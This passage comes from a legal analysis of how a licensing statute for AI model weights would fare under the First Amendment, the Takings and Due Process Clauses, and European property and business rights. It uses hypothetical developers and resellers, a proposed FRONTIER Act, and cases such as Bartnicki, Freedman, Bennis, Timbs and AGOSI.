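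E could also argue that it played no part in the original breach. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he had taken no part in recording it and the call concerned a public issue. But in 2003 the California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a man who had reposted the DVD program, because the code's technical details weren't a matter of public concern. The following year, a lower court lifted the order against him because so many people already had the code. A licensing statute should therefore base its ban on the model's danger, which remains after a leak, rather than on its secrecy.

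Restricting hosted access also raises a First Amendment problem because customers receive text. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs aren't protected speech, since neither the developer nor the user has conceived or endorsed the ideas in them. However, regulating outputs can indirectly burden human speech, so the First Amendment still applies in a weaker form. D would have a weak claim for its hospital software, but a newspaper that used C's service to analyse documents would have a stronger one. The government could answer that the newspaper can use another model.

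In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any regime for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is a sensible precaution, because if Congress left the protections out and a court later ruled that weights were speech, the whole regime could fail, including its rules for the most dangerous models.

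The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court itself if it wants to ban a film, and prove its case there. The FRONTIER Act's rules on court review fall short on all three points. The government could reply that these requirements don't apply to permits that have nothing to do with the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about park event permits, the Court required only clear standards and effective court review.

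A licensing regime could meet the stricter rule without much difficulty. The regulator could freeze transfers at once but would have to apply to a judge within two weeks and prove that the model lacked a licence it needed. Such cases would often be simple, since a register would show whether the model had one. Proving that a model was derived from an unlicensed one would take longer, and the judge might have to extend the freeze while a laboratory compared their weights.

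### Property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. B could argue that an order to delete a $40 million model is a taking, especially since B did nothing wrong.

Innocent owners have lost their property without compensation. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), a man had sex with a prostitute in a car that he owned jointly with his wife. A state court ordered the car forfeited, and his wife, who hadn't known what he was doing, asked for her share of its value. The Supreme Court ruled against her by five votes to four. It held that a state doesn't have to pay for property it has lawfully acquired through a power other than eminent domain (compulsory purchase).

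Legislators and courts have since limited forfeiture. In 2000 Congress gave innocent owners a defence in most federal civil forfeitures. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the state tried to seize a drug offender's $42,000 car, worth more than four times the maximum fine for his crime. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on excessive fines applies to the states as well as the federal government. The ban covers forfeitures that are at least partly punishment, so a statute should make clear that deletion protects the public and doesn't punish B.

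Restricting resale alone is the easiest to defend. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, including those people already owned, partly because the owners could still keep them or give them away. An order to delete a model goes further, and a closer example is the federal rule that made owners destroy or surrender bump stocks, which let a rifle fire faster. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), an appeals court denied the owners compensation because a much older ban on machine guns had limited their property rights from the start. That precedent is weaker now because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that bump stocks weren't machine guns.

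The date of the purchase could therefore decide B's claim. If the licensing statute was already in force, the government can argue that B never had a right to keep an unlicensed model. If Congress passed the statute later and applied it to a model B had bought lawfully, B would have a much better case. In that case, the statute should offer B compensation or let it apply for a licence before it has to delete anything. B would also have to show that it has property in the weights, probably as a trade secret.

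### Notice, reasons and delay

The Fifth Amendment also guarantees due process, which usually means notice and a hearing before the government takes something away. Mark and Scher think this is a negligible problem for licensing, although they advise legislators to specify what a developer is entitled to and from when. They are probably right about a developer still waiting for permission to release its model. But B and C have more to lose because they already run businesses that depend on the model.

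In an emergency the government can act before holding a hearing, provided that one follows promptly. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders that closed dangerous mines immediately. The mining statute required a decision within five days on an operator's request for temporary relief. The FRONTIER Act would allow 30 days, and B would get no hearing. A licensing statute should offer B and C a short hearing on temporary relief within a week, because a company that loses most of its customers in 45 days gains little from winning later. American courts can cancel an unlawful order, but the general law on reviewing agency decisions doesn't let them award damages.

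Holders also need to know the reasons for a restriction in enough detail to answer them. Harvard Law Review points out that the June letter to Anthropic didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this for the developer. B and C should get at least a summary of the evidence for the breach and of any proof that B's model descends from A's. The regulator could leave out details that would help someone misuse the model.

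### European rights

In Europe, a court would consider whether the restriction was proportionate. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to run a business. Governments may limit these rights in the public interest, but must strike a fair balance between the two.

In *AGOSI v United Kingdom* (1986), a German company sold gold coins to two men whose cheque bounced. Customs officers seized the coins when the men tried to smuggle them into Britain. The company was innocent and still claimed to own the coins, but the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. British law let the company ask for the coins back, and the authorities could consider how careful it had been.

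A European licensing statute should therefore let B show what checks it made. Before ordering deletion, the regulator should also have to explain why a milder measure, such as sealing B's copy until A applies for a licence, would not be enough. The regulator could easily justify deletion if the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, but would struggle to do so if the model was harmless and A had merely applied a week late.
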